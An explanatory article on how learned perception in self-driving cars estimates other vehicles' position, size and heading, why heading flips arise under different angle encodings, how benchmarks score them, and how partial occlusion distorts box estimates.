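# How learned perception in self-driving cars fails under partial occlusion and heading error

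## How a driving system represents other vehicles

A self-driving car's perception software uses sensor data to estimate what surrounds the car, and other software uses that estimate to choose a path and speed. For each nearby vehicle, perception estimates a position, a size and a heading, which is the direction the front points, usually from a view of only one or two sides. If the estimate places a truck's rear corner half a metre too far to the side, the car may steer through the space the corner occupies. Most perception software today is learned, meaning that developers adjust a neural network until its outputs for recorded scenes come close to the correct answers. Engineers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the vehicles around it.

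### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. A pixel therefore gives an object's direction but not its distance, and a small car nearby can cover the same pixels as a large one further away. In their survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Qian, Lai and Li (2022) call recovering depth from images an ill-posed inverse problem, meaning that many different scenes fit the same image. With two cameras side by side, software can match points between the two images and work out depth from the shift, though this takes extra computation.

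LiDAR measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A pulse that returns after 133 billionths of a second has hit a surface 20 metres away. Each echo gives one point in space, and a full sweep gives a point cloud. One Velodyne unit described in a survey by Qian and colleagues produces about 120,000 points per sweep at ten sweeps a second. The cloud is still sparse. If the surrounding space is divided into small cubes, only around 1 to 3 percent of them contain a point in the two public datasets the survey mentions. The points also lie only on surfaces that face the sensor.

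Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. Zoox (2025), Amazon's robotaxi company, says its radars measure how far away a road user is and how fast it moves. Radar measures speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. This captures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at right angles registers almost no speed. Radar also keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust, which is one reason Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives for carrying all three sensors.

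A driving system's sensors do not measure the centre of another car, which sits inside the bodywork where laser pulses do not reach. If only the rear bumper is in view, they cannot measure the car's length either. Software has to infer the centre, full dimensions and heading, as well as the type of vehicle and what its driver is about to do.

### The box and the view from above

Driving systems usually represent these inferences as a 3D bounding box, a rectangular block that just encloses the vehicle. Seven numbers describe the box: its centre (*x*, *y*, *z*), length *l*, width *w*, height *h*, and heading *θ*. The heading, also called yaw, is the direction the vehicle's front points, measured as an angle about the vertical axis. Qian and colleagues follow most earlier work in preferring these seven numbers to the coordinates of the box's eight corners, which take 24 numbers, many of them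 redundant.

The numbers need a frame of reference. A common choice puts the origin on the ego vehicle, with *x* pointing forward, *y* to the left and *z* up. A heading of 0 degrees then means that the other car points the same way as the ego vehicle, and 180 degrees means that it points the opposite way. Turning a box by 180 degrees leaves it covering exactly the same space, so the heading carries information that the outline does not. (Networks encode the angle in several ways, with different weaknesses.)

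Cars mostly stay on the ground, so for many purposes the height can go. The bird's-eye view is the scene from directly above, in which each box becomes a rectangle with a centre, length, width and heading. The front left corner, for instance, lies at

(*x* + (*l*/2) cos *θ* − (*w*/2) sin *θ*, *y* + (*l*/2) sin *θ* + (*w*/2) cos *θ*).

The bird's-eye view is also convenient for combining data from different sensors. Camera pixels and LiDAR points have no common format, but a network can project the features it extracts from each onto the same ground plane. *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026) illustrates this approach with a method called BEVFusion.

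### Vehicles in partial view

A car's near side blocks the view of its far side, which Qian and colleagues call self-occlusion. Partial occlusion here means that another object hides part of a vehicle from the sensors, as when a van stands in front of a parked car and only the last metre and a half of the car shows. A truncated vehicle has nothing in front of it but runs past the edge of a camera's image, and a neighbouring camera may well capture the rest.

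An amodal estimate covers the vehicle's whole extent, including the parts that no sensor reaches. For the car behind the van, a box around the visible part would be 1.5 metres long, while the amodal box should be about 4.5 metres long. The network fills in the missing 3 metres using what it learned about the usual shapes of cars during training. A driving system needs the amodal box because it could also collide with the hidden part of the car.

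### One parked car through four stages

Suppose a car is stopped at the kerb, with its centre 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 3 metres to the right. Both vehicles face the same way, and the ego vehicle is approaching at 10 metres per second. In the textbook design, four pieces of software process information about the stopped car in turn.

The detector runs first, taking the current LiDAR sweep and camera images as input. The parked car appears in the sweep as a patch of points on its rear and left side, and in the images as a patch of pixels. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The parked car's box might have the class "car", a score of 0.93, a centre at (20, −3), a length of 4.5 metres, a width of 1.8 metres, a height of 1.5 metres and a heading of 0.

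The tracker receives a list of boxes from each sweep and decides which boxes belong to the same vehicle. Suppose the centre of a parked car is 20 metres away in one sweep and 19 metres away in the next, a tenth of a second later. The localization software estimates that the ego vehicle has moved forward by 1 metre in that time, so the other car must be standing still. A shift of just 10 centimetres in the measured position between two sweeps would imply a speed of 1 metre per second, so trackers smooth over many sweeps before they pass on a velocity. The tracker outputs a box with an identity, a speed and a short history for each vehicle.

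Motion prediction uses a car's history, usually together with a map, to estimate where the car will be over the next few seconds. The output is commonly a set of possible futures, each with a probability, such as perhaps 95 percent that a parked car stays put and 5 percent that it pulls out. Heading matters because a car leaving the kerb normally drives off forwards. According to The Robot Report, Zoox's software predicts about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second.

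The planner receives the boxes and the weighted futures and chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle. It needs the distance to the nearest surface of the box. The parked car's left side lies 2.1 metres from the ego vehicle's line of travel (the support distance), so an ego vehicle 2 metres wide has 1.1 metres of clearance. The planner might keep to that line, or move over a little in case a door opens. Control software then converts the plan into steering and braking.

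Real systems merge or skip stages. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025), a study of how detection errors affect planning, uses only two stages. A detector outputs boxes with velocities, and a learned planner takes those boxes and a bird's-eye-view map and returns a trajectory.

### How developers train and score a detector

To train a detector, people first draw a box around every vehicle in a set of recordings. Each box covers the whole vehicle, including hidden parts, and people often place it using other moments in the recording when more of the vehicle was visible. The network then outputs its own boxes for each scene. The training program pairs these with the labelled boxes, measures the differences in position, size and heading, and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce those differences. It also pushes the score of each correctly paired box towards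 1 and the score of each unpaired box towards 0. After many thousands of scenes, the detector's estimates of hidden parts reflect the vehicles in the recordings.

The vehicles in a network's training data are mostly cars. In the training portion of nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, Qian and colleagues count 413,318 labelled cars, 72,815 trucks, 20,701 trailers and 13,163 buses, or about 31 cars for every bus.

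Researchers score a detected box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area or volume where the two overlap divided by the total area or volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a car measures 4 metres by 2 from above and the detected box is correct except that it sits 1 metre too far forward, the overlap is 3 × 2 = 6 square metres, the total area covered is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 square metres, and the IoU is 0.6. A sideways shift of only half a metre also gives 0.6.

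A benchmark counts a detected box as correct if its intersection over union with a real vehicle's box is above a threshold, often 0.7 for cars. Average precision summarizes a detector's whole output in one number. In a test with three real cars, A, B and C, a detector might output four boxes, ranked from most to least confident. Going down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars found so far.

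| Score | Best IoU | Correct at 0.7? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 (car A) | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 (car B) | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 (car C) | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 0 (empty road) | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The detector reaches the first third of recall at precision 1 and the second at precision 2/3, but it never reaches the last third, so its average precision is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 0 = 5/9, or about 0.56. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the box for car B counts too. The detector then finds all three cars before its first mistake, so the same boxes give an average precision of 1.0.

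### Modular and end-to-end designs

Modular software is made of separate stages with readable outputs between them. An engineer can easily check whether a parked car appears in the list of boxes that represent other vehicles. But the planner never receives details the list leaves out, such as front wheels turned towards the road or a driver in the seat.

End-to-end training is meant to address that drawback. The training program measures the error in the final driving decision and works backwards through the entire network, so the parts nearest the sensors also learn what helps the driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, saying that the corrections in the company's network run all the way from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

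An "end-to-end" driving system can still have modules, because the term describes how a system is trained, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explains in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Even EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini, can output a list of objects as well as a path. For the driving task, Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows EMMA taking camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the ego vehicle's recent motion, and returning future waypoints. Waymo's researchers reported that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computation to deploy.

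Vision-language-action models take in images and text and output driving actions, and some write out intermediate reasoning first. NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* presents the company's open Alpamayo models, which are of this type, and reports that training one on reasoning data cut its trajectory error on a difficult test from 2.08 to 1.18. NVIDIA lists many robotaxi developers that use its chips and tools, but names no fleet in service that uses such a model to drive. It links Alpamayo to a programme that Mercedes-Benz and Uber are still developing.

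### What robotaxis in service use

Waymo has published the most about its architecture. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects together with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns. A vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes. A "world decoder" takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates the self-driving car's trajectory. Waymo trains the whole system end to end but keeps the explicit objects, partly so that a separate onboard layer can check each trajectory before the car follows it. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same three parts. In August 2026 Waymo was still arguing against designs that go straight from pixels to steering, on the grounds that engineers cannot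 easily tell how such designs reach a decision.

A Waymo car therefore uses something like the box, plus embeddings. The 2025 account doesn't include the objects' format or how often the encoder misplaces one. Understanding AI interviewed Waymo's co-chief executive but got few details, and could only suspect that each object has a learned vector instead of hand-chosen attributes. Outsiders can't easily tell how far a wrong box would change the car's path, because the embeddings might correct the error or contain it too.

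Zoox looks more traditional. Its own account, published by CleanTechnica as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. An additional collision checker, with its own perception, can intervene against the main system's trajectory. The account gives no error rates for perception. Zoox says it aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but it does not define "significantly" or give its fleet's current figure, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the method is the company's own. In China, the robotaxi developer Pony.ai also lists fusing several sensors as a core requirement of driverless operation, in *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform* (2026).

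Tesla uses only cameras (Fortune, 2025). On the July 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy said the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised and described a network that takes in pixels and outputs controls (Sina Finance, *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, 2026, in translation). The network may still have readable stages inside it, since King of Computer Media's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025), a second-hand summary of an earlier talk by Elluswamy, mentions intermediate outputs for monitoring and debugging. None of these accounts establishes whether those outputs include a box for each vehicle, or whether the path depends on one.

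Crash reports could fill some of the gap, but Tesla has also disclosed less in these than its competitors. Electrek reports that Tesla was for a time the only operator to redact every crash narrative it filed with the US road safety regulator, but has now released all 17. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a March letter about eight incidents, Tesla asked the regulator to withhold the marked material because it "reveals details of Tesla's software".

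## How networks estimate heading and why they reverse it

For six of the seven numbers in a 3D bounding box, a larger numerical difference from the true value means a larger error. The seventh, heading, wraps around at 360 degrees, so headings of 1 and 359 degrees are only 2 degrees apart. A detector can also place a box almost perfectly and still swap the car's front and back, an error of about 180 degrees called a heading flip.

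### Why an angle is awkward to learn

Headings of 359 and 1 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 358. That can distort the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *YOLO3D* (Ali, Abdelkarim and colleagues, 2018) describes a LiDAR detector that outputs heading as a single number, scaled so that −1 and 1 stand for −180 and 180 degrees. Its loss is the squared difference between that number and the true value. If a car's heading is 179 degrees and the network estimates −179, the scaled numbers are 0.994 and −0.994, so the loss is 3.96. An estimate that is wrong by 90 degrees usually has a loss of only 0.25. Although the first estimate is only 2 degrees off, training pushes it the long way round the circle, up through 0 towards 179.

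The sensor data may also fit two opposite headings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Orientation Estimation for Joint Detection-Prediction Models*, Cui, Chou and colleagues (2020) note that a car's front and back can be hard to tell apart in LiDAR data, especially when the car is far away and returns only a few points. Earlier sweeps show which way a moving car is travelling, but they don't help when the car is parked.

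A squared loss handles uncertainty between opposite headings badly, because the output that minimizes it is the average of the possible answers. If a car is equally likely to face 0 or 180 degrees, the best single output is 90 degrees, which would put the car sideways across the lane. In *3D Bounding Box Estimation Using Deep Learning and Geometry*, Mousavian, Anguelov and colleagues (2016) object more generally that a squared loss favors the average of several plausible answers, which may be a poor estimate of every one of them.

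### Losses that ignore the front

One solution is to train the network only on the line the car lies along, ignoring which end is the front. Cui and colleagues call such methods half-range because they cover only 180 degrees.

With a sine loss, the network outputs an angle *θ̂* and training reduces the size of sin(*θ̂* − *θ*), where *θ* is the true heading. This loss treats headings of 359 and 1 degrees as close, because sin 358° and sin 2° have the same size, 0.035. But sin 180° = 0, so a reversed estimate has the same loss as a perfect one. If an estimate is wrong by 170 degrees, the sine of the error is 0.17, and training can reduce it by increasing the error to 180 degrees.

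The doubled-angle encoding has the same weakness. The network outputs two numbers, and training compares them with sin 2*θ* and cos 2*θ*. For a car at 30 degrees, the correct values are sin 60° = 0.87 and cos 60° = 0.5. A car facing the other way is at 210 degrees, which doubles to 420 degrees, a full turn more than 60, so its correct values are the same. This holds for every heading, because 2(*θ* + 180°) = 2*θ* + 360°. The detector halves the doubled angle to recover the heading, but the output doesn't determine which of two opposite headings is right.

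For some purposes, it is enough to know a box's axis without knowing which end is the front. *IndoorBEV* (2026), a study of perception for indoor robots, treats boxes this way. Using the doubled angle instead of the angle itself cut its median error from 58.1 to 0.35 degrees in simulation. On real data, where objects were partly out of view and returned few points, the error fell only from 40.0 to 24.6 degrees. *WildDet3D* (2026), a general-purpose detector, folds every heading into a half circle before training, so the labels no longer distinguish front from back.

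A self-driving car needs to know which end of another vehicle is the front. Assuming that a vehicle's front faces its direction of travel works for most moving cars, but it fails for a car that is reversing or a vehicle being towed backwards, such as the pickup truck that two Waymo cars hit in 2023. Some detectors add a separate output that predicts which end is the front.

The network in *Radar Voxel Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Nobis, Shafiei and colleagues, 2021) estimates the sine of the angle between a car and a reference direction. Angles of 30 and 150 degrees both have a sine of 0.5, so a classifier also estimates whether the car points within 90 degrees of the reference. The classifier in an earlier detector, SECOND, separated positive from negative angles, so it could not distinguish 30 from 150 degrees. On nuScenes, replacing a simple angle loss with the new method reduced the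 average heading error from 0.57 to 0.35 radians (33 to 20 degrees). Average precision for cars rose from 52.7 to 54.9 percent, although that score ignores heading. Nobis and colleagues suggest that the easier heading task also helped the network learn the other box parameters.

### Outputs that keep the front

A more direct approach is to output the sine and cosine of the heading itself. The two numbers describe a point on a circle of radius 1, where 359 and 1 degrees are neighbours and opposite headings lie on opposite sides. The arctangent converts the point back into an angle. Ali and colleagues object that the two outputs are not constrained to belong to the same angle. For example, a network might output 0.3 and 0.4, which are not the sine and cosine of any angle. The arctangent still returns a usable 37 degrees, so the objection matters mainly when both numbers are close to zero and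 a tiny change can reverse the heading.

Flips cause a bigger problem because they produce large losses during training. Cui and colleagues use a smooth L1 loss, which grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones. In its usual form, the loss for a car at 0 degrees is 0.015 if the estimate is off by 10 degrees and 1.5, a hundred times as much, if it is reversed. These large losses keep recurring because the network has little evidence of which end is the front for many parked cars. Cui and colleagues think this uses up learning capacity that would otherwise improve the rest of the box.

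MultiBin, the method of Mousavian and colleagues, first makes a coarse choice and then refines it. It divides the circle into overlapping ranges, or bins. For each bin, the network outputs a confidence that the heading lies there, plus the sine and cosine of a correction to the bin's central angle. With bins centred on 0 and 180 degrees, a car at 170 degrees should get a high confidence for the second bin and a correction of −10 degrees. The loss has two parts:

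*L* = *L*<sub>conf</sub> + *w* *L*<sub>loc</sub>, where *L*<sub>loc</sub> = −(1/*n*) Σ cos(*θ* − *c*<sub>i</sub> − Δ*θ*<sub>i</sub>).

*L*<sub>conf</sub> measures whether the confidences favour the right bin, and *w* sets the balance between the parts of the loss. The sum runs over the *n* bins that contain the true heading, with centres *c*<sub>i</sub> and corrections Δ*θ*<sub>i</sub>. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when centre and correction add up to the true heading. If the network cannot distinguish front from back, it can give the bins for the two opposite headings similar confidence and still keep each correction precise.

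The flip-aware loss of Cui and colleagues gets a similar result without bins. The network outputs a sine, a cosine and a flip probability *p*<sub>f</sub>, the estimated chance that the heading is reversed. Training calculates the sine-cosine loss twice, once for the heading as it stands (*L*<sub>full</sub>) and once after turning it by 180 degrees (*L*<sub>flipped</sub>). The total is

*L* = *L*<sub>half</sub> + min(*L*<sub>full</sub>, *L*<sub>flipped</sub>) + cross-entropy(*p*<sub>f</sub>),

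where *L*<sub>half</sub> is the doubled-angle loss and cross-entropy is a standard loss for yes-or-no estimates. Suppose the true heading is 0 and the network outputs 178 degrees. The turned heading, 358 degrees, is nearly right, so the minimum is small. Training moves the output towards 180 degrees and the flip probability towards 1. When the detector runs, software turns any heading whose flip probability is above 0.5. If that probability was 0.9, the detector reports a heading of 358 degrees with a remaining flip probability of 0.1.

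| Encoding | Network's output | Loss for a reversed heading |
|---|---|---|
| Sine loss | *θ̂* | 0 |
| Doubled angle | sin 2*θ̂*, cos 2*θ̂* | 0 |
| Sine and cosine | sin *θ̂*, cos *θ̂* | large |
| MultiBin | a confidence and a correction for each bin | large if the wrong bin has high confidence |
| Flip-aware | sin *θ̂*, cos *θ̂*, *p*<sub>f</sub> | only the cross-entropy for *p*<sub>f</sub> |

### Getting a heading from a camera image

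A picture of a car shows the car's angle to the camera's line of sight, which is not the same as its heading on the road. Take the parked car from the earlier example, 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The line of sight to it points 8.5 degrees to the right of straight ahead, so the image shows the rear and a sliver of the left side. When the car is only 5 metres ahead, that angle grows to 31 degrees and much more of the side is visible. In a picture cropped to the car, it appears to have turned by about 22 degrees, although its heading hasn't changed.

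Mousavian and colleagues therefore train their network to estimate the local orientation *θ*<sub>l</sub>, the car's angle relative to the line of sight. Software calculates the direction of that line, *θ*<sub>ray</sub>, from the position of the crop in the full image and the known geometry of the camera. The heading is the sum:

*θ* = *θ*<sub>ray</sub> + *θ*<sub>l</sub>.

For the parked car, with angles to the left counted as positive, this gives −8.5 + 8.5 = 0 degrees at first and −31 + 31 = 0 degrees later. A network given only the crop could not tell that the two views show the same heading.

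To find out which parts of the picture mattered, the researchers slid a small grey patch across it and recorded how the estimate changed. The estimate changed most when the patch covered tyres, lights or side mirrors, which another vehicle can easily hide.

On KITTI, an older public driving dataset, dividing the circle into two bins raised the orientation score (heading accuracy, where 1 is perfect) from 0.89 to 0.98. Using 16 bins lowered it slightly to 0.96 because each bin had fewer training examples. On the official test set, Mousavian and colleagues converted their scores into heading errors of 3, 6 and 8 degrees for cars that KITTI classes as easy, moderate and hard. *MonoLite3D* (2025), a lightweight camera network, still combines MultiBin with the line of sight.

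### How benchmarks score heading

Plain average precision does not penalise a reversed heading. A reversed box covers the same space, so its intersection over union with the true box stays the same. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026), which reversing a box does not change either. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) added heading errors to otherwise perfect boxes and passed them to a planner in simulation. The planner's driving score fell as the errors grew, while mean average precision stayed at 100.

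Three other scores account for heading. KITTI uses average orientation similarity (AOS), which weights precision by (1 + cos Δ)/2, where Δ is the heading error. The Waymo Open Dataset uses average precision weighted by heading (APH), which gives each correct box a weight that falls linearly from 1 at no heading error to 0 at 180 degrees. nuScenes uses average orientation error (AOE), the mean heading error of the matched boxes in radians.

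| Heading error | Weight in AOS | Weight in APH | Error counted in AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 3.14 |

Suppose a detector finds all four cars in a scene, with no false alarms, but reverses the heading of the one it is least confident about. Average precision is 1.0. As detections are added in order of confidence, the weighted precision is 1, 1, 1 and then 0.75, so AOS and APH are both about 0.94. AOE is 3.14/4 = 0.79 radians, or 45 degrees, although three headings are exact and the fourth is off by 180 degrees.

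An average doesn't show how errors are distributed. Mousavian and colleagues' 8-degree figure comes from an orientation score of 0.9946. A detector would get that score if every car were wrong by about 8 degrees, or if one car in 185 were reversed and the rest were perfect. Those two detectors would pose quite different problems for a planner. Tanaka and colleagues add that heading-weighted scores don't account for object size. A 30-degree error gives 0.83 for both a bicycle and a large vehicle, even though the large vehicle's corners move much further.

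nuScenes also combines its measures into one detection score, in which heading counts for at most a tenth. Average errors above 1 radian all get the same zero credit for heading. A detector that reverses a third of all vehicles is already past that limit, so it loses no further points if it reverses the rest.

### The 2020 comparison

Cui and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit compared the heading encodings in a single network, MultiXNet. It takes half a second of LiDAR sweeps and a detailed map, and outputs boxes and predicted paths for the next three seconds. They changed the heading output and its loss, trained each version three times on nuScenes, and averaged the results. For the half-range versions, they used the direction of the predicted path to decide which end of a vehicle was the front. The prediction error is the distance between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions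 after three seconds.

| Encoding | Average precision | AOS | Heading error, all vehicles | Heading error, moving | Prediction error, all vehicles | Prediction error, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled angle | 60.8 | 40.7 | 59.9° | 4.7° | 0.99 m | 2.80 m |
| Sine loss | 59.5 | 39.8 | 60.2° | 5.0° | 0.97 m | 2.76 m |
| Sine and cosine | 57.1 | 55.1 | 8.2° | 2.4° | 1.01 m | 2.79 m |
| MultiBin, 2 bins | 57.3 | 55.0 | 9.4° | 3.0° | 1.01 m | 2.73 m |
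| MultiBin, 4 bins | 58.0 | 55.5 | 9.8° | 2.6° | 1.01 m | 2.78 m |
| Flip-aware | 60.7 | 57.9 | 9.6° | 2.2° | 0.99 m | 2.75 m |

The doubled angle had the highest average precision, and its angular error was only 1.7 degrees when the researchers ignored front and back. But its AOS was a third lower than its average precision, about what would result if one vehicle in three were reversed. Sine and cosine reversed far fewer vehicles but had an average precision 3.7 points lower. The flip-aware version recovered nearly all of that loss and kept the heading error below 10 degrees.

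The predicted positions after three seconds were barely affected by heading, with average errors between 0.97 and 1.01 metres even though heading errors ranged from 8 to 60 degrees. Parked cars explain most of this. A parked car will be in the same place three seconds later whichever way its box points, so its prediction error is close to zero. With the doubled angle, the average prediction error was 2.80 metres for moving vehicles and 0.99 metres for all vehicles, so at most about 35 percent of the vehicles were moving. If the other 65 percent were parked, their average heading error must have been around 90 degrees, as expected from choosing the front at random.

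MultiXNet also uses the LiDAR and map features around each vehicle to predict its path, so a wrong heading doesn't necessarily make the predicted path wrong. The three-second average is therefore weak evidence that heading flips are harmless. Flips matter most when a parked car pulls out, and those few moments have little effect on an average over every vehicle.

The researchers also tested the flip-aware loss with parts removed. Without the flip probability, the heading error fell from 9.6 to 7.8 degrees, the lowest figure in the study, but average precision dropped from 60.7 to 58.9. Without the doubled-angle part, average precision was 59.6 and the heading error was 10.1 degrees. The flip probability thus improved the boxes and provided a measure of uncertainty, but also caused slightly more reversals.

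### Expressing doubt about heading

When Cui and colleagues grouped vehicles by flip probability, the groups with higher probabilities had larger heading errors. Moving vehicles had lower flip probabilities than stationary ones. A planner that receives a flip probability of 0.4 for a parked car can allow for the car leaving in either direction, which it would have no reason to do if it received only a heading.

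Uncertainty of a few degrees needs a different description from uncertainty about which end of the car is the front. *ANGLE* (2026) presents a statistical method for estimating angles with 95 percent prediction intervals and tests it on photographs of everyday objects. An interval of 5 degrees either side of the estimate is a sensible summary for a car whose front is obvious. But if the car might face either of two opposite directions, a single interval that covers both must also include many implausible sideways headings.

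The network in *Orient Anything V2* (2026) outputs a probability distribution over horizontal directions, which can have several peaks or none. Multiple peaks represent the equivalent fronts of a symmetrical object, such as a square table. A car has only one front, but the sensor data may not show which end it is, and a distribution trained on symmetrical objects does not automatically capture that uncertainty.

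### Encodings and errors in current detectors

Many recent detectors still represent heading as a sine and cosine. *Resource-Efficient 3D Shape and Orientation Estimation of Road Users* (2026), which combines a roadside camera with radar, does this for cars and bicycles. Fitting a shape to the few radar points from a bicycle had made its estimated heading jump from frame to frame.

*ExQuery* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also represents heading as a two-part direction vector, in a detector that uses only cameras. The detector's average orientation error on nuScenes is 0.400 radians, or 23 degrees. The other camera detectors in the paper's comparison, which use the same image size and the same type of image network, range from 0.373 to 0.580 radians. These averages cover object classes that include pedestrians and bicycles, and they do not separate flips from smaller errors.

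*GeoPillars* (Dumbre, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) separated reversals from other heading errors for cars in seven LiDAR detectors that each used a single sweep. The detectors reversed between 0.80 and 3.66 percent of the cars they matched. At its normal input density, CenterPoint, a widely used design, had the largest average heading error of the seven, 0.149 radians, but the smallest, 0.042 radians, when reversals were ignored. Beyond 40 metres, its error was 0.445 radians with reversals and 0.065 without, which implies that it reversed roughly one distant car in eight.

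These rates may not hold on real roads. The LiDAR data was simulated, nearly half the cars in the test set were aligned almost exactly with the ego vehicle's lane, and all seven detectors performed poorly on real nuScenes data.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that deliberate changes to nuScenes input degraded the detector's heading estimates more than its position or size estimates, even when it identified the object correctly.

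Waymo's research model STELLAR has some of the best published results on the Waymo Open Dataset, with an average precision of 84.3 and an APH of 83.9 for vehicles (Li, Huang et al., 2026). Even if reversals caused the whole gap between the two scores, the model would reverse the heading of only about one matched vehicle in 200. Heading is harder to estimate for pedestrians, whose scores are 87.5 and 84.7. The model combines the current frame with three earlier ones, which can reveal a vehicle's motion and show partly hidden vehicles from other angles.

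However, the small gap for vehicles reflects only the easier objects that the detector locates well. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) states that this difficulty level covers objects with more than five LiDAR points that the dataset does not mark as hard, and that a vehicle's box must reach an intersection over union of 0.7. If a detector misplaces a half-hidden car badly enough to miss that threshold, the car lowers both scores, but its heading is left out of the comparison.

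## What partial occlusion does to position, size and heading estimates

A detector's amodal estimate of a half-hidden vehicle relies on what its network learned about typical vehicles. This usually works because vehicles of the same type are alike. *ZVeC* (2026), a method for completing the shapes of scanned vehicles, also relies on this similarity, in parked cars. The detector's estimate goes wrong when the hidden part of a vehicle differs from that of a typical one.

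In the earlier example of a car behind a van, a box around only the visible 1.5 metres would be 3 metres too short, and its centre would be 1.5 metres too far back. Both errors disappear if the network outputs a typical length of 4.5 metres, measured forward from the visible rear bumper. A typical length is less reliable if the partly hidden vehicle is a large delivery van, because vans with identical rear doors may be 6 or 7 metres long. If the network outputs 6 metres for a 7-metre van, the box ends 1 metre short of the real front and its centre is half a metre too far back. When only one end is visible, an error in length shifts the estimated position of the hidden end by the full error and the centre by half of it.

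Benchmarks differ in how much they penalise this. The box around the visible 1.5 metres has an intersection over union of only 1/3 with the true box, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. nuScenes instead checks whether the centres lie within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres of each other and averages the four results, so the same box counts as correct at two of the four thresholds. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* explains that matching by centres separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which sparse LiDAR data often cannot support. A detector can therefore achieve a respectable average precision on nuScenes while producing boxes that cover only the visible part of an object.

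### Outlines cut short in LiDAR data

Xu, Zhong and Neumann (2021), in *Behind the Curtain*, give three reasons why part of a vehicle is missing from a LiDAR sweep. Another object may block the laser. Some materials and reflection angles keep the pulse from returning, which they call signal miss. And the near side of every vehicle hides its far side. (Dirt on the sensor also blocks the view, but in the same directions in every sweep.)

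Seen from above, the points from a lidar scan of an unobstructed car form an L if the sensor is behind the car and to one side. The long arm follows the car's side, the short arm follows its rear, and they meet at the car's corner. Together they give the car's length, its width and the line it lies along. If a van blocks the view of the car's front half, the long arm ends where the van starts to hide the car, not at the front bumper. If the van hides the rear instead, only a straight piece of the side remains. The nearest end of that piece looks like a corner of the car, although the bodywork continues behind the van.

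A shorter visible line also makes the heading less certain. Suppose measurement errors shift one end of the line sideways by 5 centimetres relative to the other. If the car's full 4.5 metres are visible, this tilts the line by 0.6 degrees. If only 1.5 metres are visible, it tilts the line by 1.9 degrees. The box continues this tilt through the hidden part, which puts the front of the car 15 centimetres out of place.

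Much larger errors are possible when only one straight line is in view. A line 1.8 metres long could be the entire rear of a car that points away from the ego vehicle, or the visible part of the side of a car standing across the road. The two headings differ by 90 degrees, and the car's centre would be 2.25 metres behind the line in the first case but only 0.9 metres behind it in the second. Rieken and Maurer (2020), in *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving*, point out that turning the box by 90 degrees swaps its length and width, so the same points fit both descriptions.

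### Checking whether an edge is real

Rieken and Maurer built their system for Stadtpilot, a research project on automated driving in cities. It uses hand-written geometry instead of a learned detector, which makes its treatment of occlusion easy to follow. The system groups LiDAR points into clusters, classifies each cluster's shape from above as a line, an L or a trapezoid, and fits a box to it. It then picks the nearest corner or side as a reference point, but that corner or side may be an artefact of another object blocking the view.

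A ray-tracing check looks for such artefacts. The software stores each sweep by laser direction, so it can quickly look up what the pulses at the edges of the box hit. If they hit something nearer than the car, that object may be hiding more of the car, and the software does not treat the edge as the car's real end. If there is nothing nearer, the edge counts as real. Rieken and Maurer then give each dimension one of three labels. For a car 4.5 metres long, the labels would work like this:

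| Label | Real ends in view | Visible length | What the software can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | both | 4.5 m | the car is 4.5 m long |
| Single-sided open | one | 1.5 m | the car is at least 1.5 m long, measured from a known end |
| Double-sided open | none | 2 m | the car is at least 2 m long, and its centre is uncertain |

The labels stop later software from treating a minimum length as a measured one. The seven numbers of an ordinary box don't record this distinction. A learned detector may output a length of 4.5 metres whether both bumpers were visible or only one.

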